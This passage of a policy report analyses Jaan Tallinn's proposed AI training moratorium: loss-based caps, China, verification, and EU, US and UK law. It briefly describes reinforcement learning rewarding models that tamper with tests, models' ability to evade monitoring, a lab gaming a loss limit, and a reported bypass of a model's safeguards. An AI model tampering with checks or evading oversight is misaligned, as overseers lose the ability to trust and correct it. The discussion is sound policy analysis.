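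Tallinn's moratorium lacks a point at which training must stop and a condition for continuing past it. A limit on loss per token could supply the stopping point, but it would be hard to set fairly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a loss of 1.2 per word, but one uses 1.2 tokens per word and the other 1.5. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, so a rule that stops training when loss per token falls below 0.9 would stop only the second.

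In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover think that a third party could fix this with a shared set of test texts, but they worry more about cheating. A lab could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Pachocki doesn't say who would do the auditing.

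Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but objects that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and its o3 about 0.902, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Yet o3 was more capable, scoring 149 points to GPT-4.5's 137 on the index of overall ability that Anthropic uses, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

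More worryingly, Kaplan argues that a cap would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. This method rewards a model for getting results, so a badly designed task can reward cheating. If a coding exercise checks only that the tests pass, a model may learn to tamper with the tests. Anthropic has thousands of these training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

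Kaplan works for a company that a cap would restrict, but anyone can check his argument by comparing the figures for GPT-4.5 and o3. The argument also applies to Tallinn's moratorium. If it halted new pretraining but not reinforcement learning, labs would have even more reason to shift to reinforcement learning than under a cap, because they would have nothing else to improve. To avoid that, the moratorium would have to cover both stages.

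Even if all training stopped, researchers would keep finding better training methods with the help of existing models, and chip makers would keep making chips. Larsen and colleagues call this build-up of unused progress an overhang. Capabilities could jump when the limit ends or a lab breaks it. In their view, a delay is still worthwhile unless the later rush does more harm than the extra time did good, and governments could reduce the danger by lifting limits gradually. The lack of an exit plan in Tallinn's moratorium is therefore a safety problem as well as a political one.

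### Is "the next few years" too soon?

Tallinn told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if AI does not stay under human control. No scientific consensus supports that timeline. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

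Evidence since then favours Tallinn on the pace of AI research. In November the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely advanced in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved hugely by GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this pattern comes partly from how OpenAI measured pretraining progress, but Mowshowitz doubts it. Amodei, who opposes a pause, says that models cannot yet build their successors without people but could do so "in the near future".

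This evidence supports the early part of Tallinn's story, in which AI speeds up AI research. It isn't evidence about extinction, and the later part of the story, in which AI no longer needs people, remains about as speculative as before. Tallinn thinks an AI barely able to sustain itself might do massive damage before a far more capable one arrives, which would make events hard to predict from theory.

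His best reply is that the case for acting now does not depend on knowing when the danger would arrive. If governments need two or three years to negotiate a halt, they have to begin while the evidence is still incomplete, and a government that waits for proof of imminent danger will be too late if the danger is real. This is a good argument for starting negotiations and building the means of enforcement, but a weaker one for stopping all frontier training immediately, because a halt could delay benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Leaving current models in use would preserve what they already provide, but not the benefits that need better models. Tallinn has set no end date, which matters more the less certain the timeline is. Governments could address much of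 this objection by making the halt expire after a fixed time unless they renew it.

### Would China catch up?

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If American labs were eight months ahead and Chinese labs kept up their previous pace, a six-month American pause would cut the lead to two months, and an open-ended one would eventually give Chinese labs the lead. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because labs that follow learn from the leaders' models and would probably slow down without new ones to imitate, though they would not stop.

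Tallinn told Hsu that a halt must be international, and he does not rule out that China would join. He thinks one obstacle is that people in China and elsewhere in Asia tend to confuse competence with consciousness, and so expect capable AI to become a new member of society whom they should welcome. This is a sweeping claim, and he admits that he knows little about what is happening in China.

Tallinn and Amodei hold similar views on diplomacy. Amodei also wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China, while keeping its controls on chip exports. They disagree about how much it matters who wins the race. It matters a great deal if a careful lab can keep powerful AI under control, as Amodei believes. But if nobody can yet control it, as Tallinn believes, a lead over China protects no one, including the winner. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that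 safe AI was impossible. In his answer to Hsu, Tallinn does not say whether he would want America to halt if China refused.

An agreement would also have to let each side check on the other, which is harder because the moratorium would allow existing models to stay in use. Data centres in both countries would keep running at full power, and inspectors would have to distinguish permitted use from forbidden training. Pretraining should be easier to spot than reinforcement learning, because it keeps thousands of chips in constant communication for weeks. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model repeatedly to see what it does, which looks much more like ordinary use.

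## What has Tallinn said about EU, US and UK policy, and how does the law compare?

Tallinn's proposed moratorium depends on governments. In December he told the BBC that they were becoming more aware of the risks but had done little in practice, and that none of them fully grasped what could happen in the next few years, according to The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026). He has said much less about particular laws. The evidence of his views is mostly short interview remarks and his work on official advisory bodies, whose reports do not show what any one member wanted.

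### Brussels and the United Nations

Tallinn was one of the 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in 2018. In April 2019 the group published voluntary ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability. The guidelines had only one short passage on long-term dangers, with a footnote saying that some people counted superintelligence among these dangers while many others thought it unrealistic.

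Another member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. One was AI that people can no longer understand or control, which is close to Tallinn's main worry. Metzinger complained in the press that the final text dropped some of these lines and softened the rest into "critical concerns". So the group had considered a rule against such AI and decided not to make one.

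The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated AI mainly by how people use it. A program that sorts job applications would face strict rules, but the general-purpose model it was built on would face hardly any. In 2023, while the EU's institutions negotiated the final text, the Future of Life Institute pressed them to put duties on the developers of general-purpose models and opposed a proposal by France, Germany and Italy to rely on codes of conduct instead.

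In April 2023 the institute also published a policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause*, which recommended that governments in general require outside audits and certification, regulate access to computing power, set up national AI agencies, make developers liable for harm, prevent leaks of models, pay for safety research and develop standards for identifying AI-generated content. Four of these seven recommendations overlap with Tallinn's own six priorities, but they are the institute's positions. Tallinn seems to have made no direct public comment on the Act's rules on general-purpose AI.

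The institute got much of what it wanted. Under the Act, developers of "general-purpose AI models", which can do many different tasks, must document those models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

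By Tallinn's argument, the Act's weak point is that it exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption is softened for models that a lab intends to sell, because the duty to assess risk is meant to cover a model's whole life. But a model that a lab kept for its own research would probably fall outside the Act altogether, and Tallinn fears that a lab will use its best model to build the next one.

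Tallinn also joined the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a 39-member group that the Secretary-General appointed in October 2023. He told Manifold in 2024 that joining was part of his move from supporting researchers at a distance to more direct action, but said only "we'll see what happens there" about the outcome.

The body's final report, in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel on AI, regular talks between governments, and help for poorer countries. The General Assembly created the panel and the talks in August 2025. The report said governments might need an international agency with powers to inspect and enforce if the risks became more serious, but it did not recommend creating one. A training moratorium would need such an agency, or something like it, from the start.

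### Washington

Tallinn was fairly hopeful about governments in 2024. Hsu asked him how anyone could slow AI down, given that the nuclear powers had raced ahead despite visible deaths from their tests. Tallinn said that he had no easy answers, but that the trend was positive and politicians who understood the problem had become much easier to find since ChatGPT. He mentioned legislative initiatives, new Chinese rules and an American executive order. He expected each new release to "eat into our runway as a civilization" and also to strengthen people's resolve to act.

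The executive order was presumably the one President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of safety tests. The government could not block a training run, but it would have known about a large one before it ended. Tallinn's upward trend had depended partly on this order, which President Trump revoked on his first day in office in January 2025.

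In his April 2026 interview with Hsu, Tallinn called the US government "deeply conflicted" because of what it gains from the AI companies. Two months later, the government forced one of those companies to withdraw its best models.

The Commerce Department acted on 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic unveiled Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The department barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic said this forced it to take both down for everyone, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The department used its export control powers, The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported. American export law can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so it can apply to a service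 run entirely from an American data centre.

This is probably the blocked release that Tallinn praised in December. Press reports of his BBC interview don't name the model, but Mythos 5 fits best. When the restrictions ended on 30 June, Anthropic made Fable 5 widely available but restored Mythos 5 only to a group of American organisations that the government had approved.

The government's reasons for the order had little to do with Tallinn's. By Anthropic's account, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's response and said its "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust. Both accounts concern hackers misusing a model,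 and neither mentions a model escaping human control. The order also did not stop Anthropic from training its next model.

Still, the episode shows that Washington is sometimes willing to act against a leading lab. The ban took two models off the market almost at once, without any new law. It is a less encouraging precedent for Tallinn's veto committee. The Commerce Department, which answers to the president, made the decision under a power meant for controlling what foreigners get, and the ban lasted only 18 days. The government had published no standard that a model had to meet, so a lab that wanted to avoid another ban could not have learned from this one how safe a model has to be.

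The White House's stated policy is milder. In June, Trump signed an order creating a framework for the government to vet the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to 30 days before their public release. The order describes participation as voluntary, but labs may find it hard to refuse. AP reported that OpenAI had limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers at the administration's request. Trump has also tried to limit state regulation, ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a national policy of light regulation.

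This kind of vetting could catch a model that helps hackers, but it happens after training, which is too late to prevent the danger that worries Tallinn most.

### London

Britain has been more ambitious in AI diplomacy than in AI law. In November 2023 it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Leading labs agreed there to let governments test their models before release, and Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute to do this testing, in which labs take part voluntarily. Tallinn's recorded interest in British policy is mainly in research. In 2024 he recommended to Hsu a British government agency's programme on machine-checked safety proofs.

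CMS's *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom* explains that, domestically, Britain relies on its existing regulators to apply five general principles, such as safety and fairness, in their own fields. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a minister repeated that the government wanted most AI systems regulated "at the point of use" and said that it had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for safe AI innovation, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). This is close to the opposite of what Tallinn wants, because regulators that oversee uses, such as a medical regulator checking a tool that reads X-rays, are not responsible for training runs.

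In September Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, presented an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban the development of superintelligence as a first step towards international rules. The government refused to back it but was exploring narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Two weeks later the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

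On 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds appeared on the same BBC programme as Tallinn and rejected a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away. He argued that no single country could pass such a law, because much of the race is between the United States and China. He also opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026). The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had just called for such testing to become the norm.

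Tallinn does agree with Reynolds that a halt has to be international. A British ban on training would not affect data centres in Texas. But Reynolds sees the limits of national law as a reason not to legislate, while Tallinn thinks they are a reason for the rest of the world to pay attention and use its influence.

Reynolds also argues that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passes a law. According to Constantin, who cites *The Guardian*, officials particularly fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created. This is a serious worry because the institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours, and a government that cannot test such tools has to guess what attackers will be able to do with them.

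But the EU has had binding rules for general-purpose models since 2025, and the leading American labs still sell there. Britain is a much smaller market, so a lab might find it easier to leave, but a British law modelled on the EU's would require little more of a lab that already complies with the EU's. Britain can also lose access without any rule of its own, as it did in June, when a decision in Washington cut off its users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

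Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right that it has this power, but whether using it would help with the problem Tallinn describes depends on the terms. Requiring models to pass certain tests would not stop the race, but a group of countries could refuse to buy from any lab that didn't accept inspections during training. Britain could not do much of this alone, though it might be able to with the EU.

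Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before any British AI bill. On 30 November he told MPs that AI had reached a tipping point, and his office called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Burnham and Reynolds are therefore following the same policy, though Burnham emphasises the danger of AI and Reynolds the drawbacks of acting alone.

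The compact would suit Tallinn's demand for coordination, but its announced contents don't include halting or limiting training. If every country waits for an agreement before legislating, none will have inspectors, legal powers or practical experience when one is reached. Britain could acquire these now without restricting anyone, for instance by requiring large developers to report their training runs.

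### The proposals beside current law

The strongest American rules on frontier AI are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour reporting deadline from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. All three laws let developers decide whether to train a model.

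California's law covers developers' internal use of frontier models, while the EU's mostly doesn't. Large developers must send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in that use. But the California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. If the co-founder's statement that Dina reported is accurate, that definition excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

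The EU's main step on liability was to revise its product liability rules, which are separate from the AI Act. The revised rules treat software as a product, so a person harmed by a defective AI system can claim against its maker without proving negligence. They apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. The Commission had also proposed a directive specifically on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

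Of these laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an off-switch. Under the Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The button will stop one system in one organisation, not AI hardware everywhere. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

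In the table, "partly" means that a law pursues the same aim by weaker means.

| Tallinn's proposal | EU | California, New York and Illinois | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre certification | Partly: developers must secure their infrastructure, but nobody certifies it | Partly: published safety frameworks, with audits in Illinois from 2028 | Absent |
| Speed limits on running AI | Absent | Absent | Absent |
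| Liability traced back to the developer | Partly: through product liability rules, outside the AI Act | Absent from these laws, which rely on fines | Absent: no AI-specific rule |
| Labelling of AI output | Adopted: providers must mark AI-generated content | Absent from these laws, though a separate California law covers large providers | Absent |
| Veto committees | Partly: the Commission can order a model's withdrawal from the market, but cannot veto its training | Absent | Absent |
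| Global off-switch | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Training moratorium | Absent | Absent | Absent |
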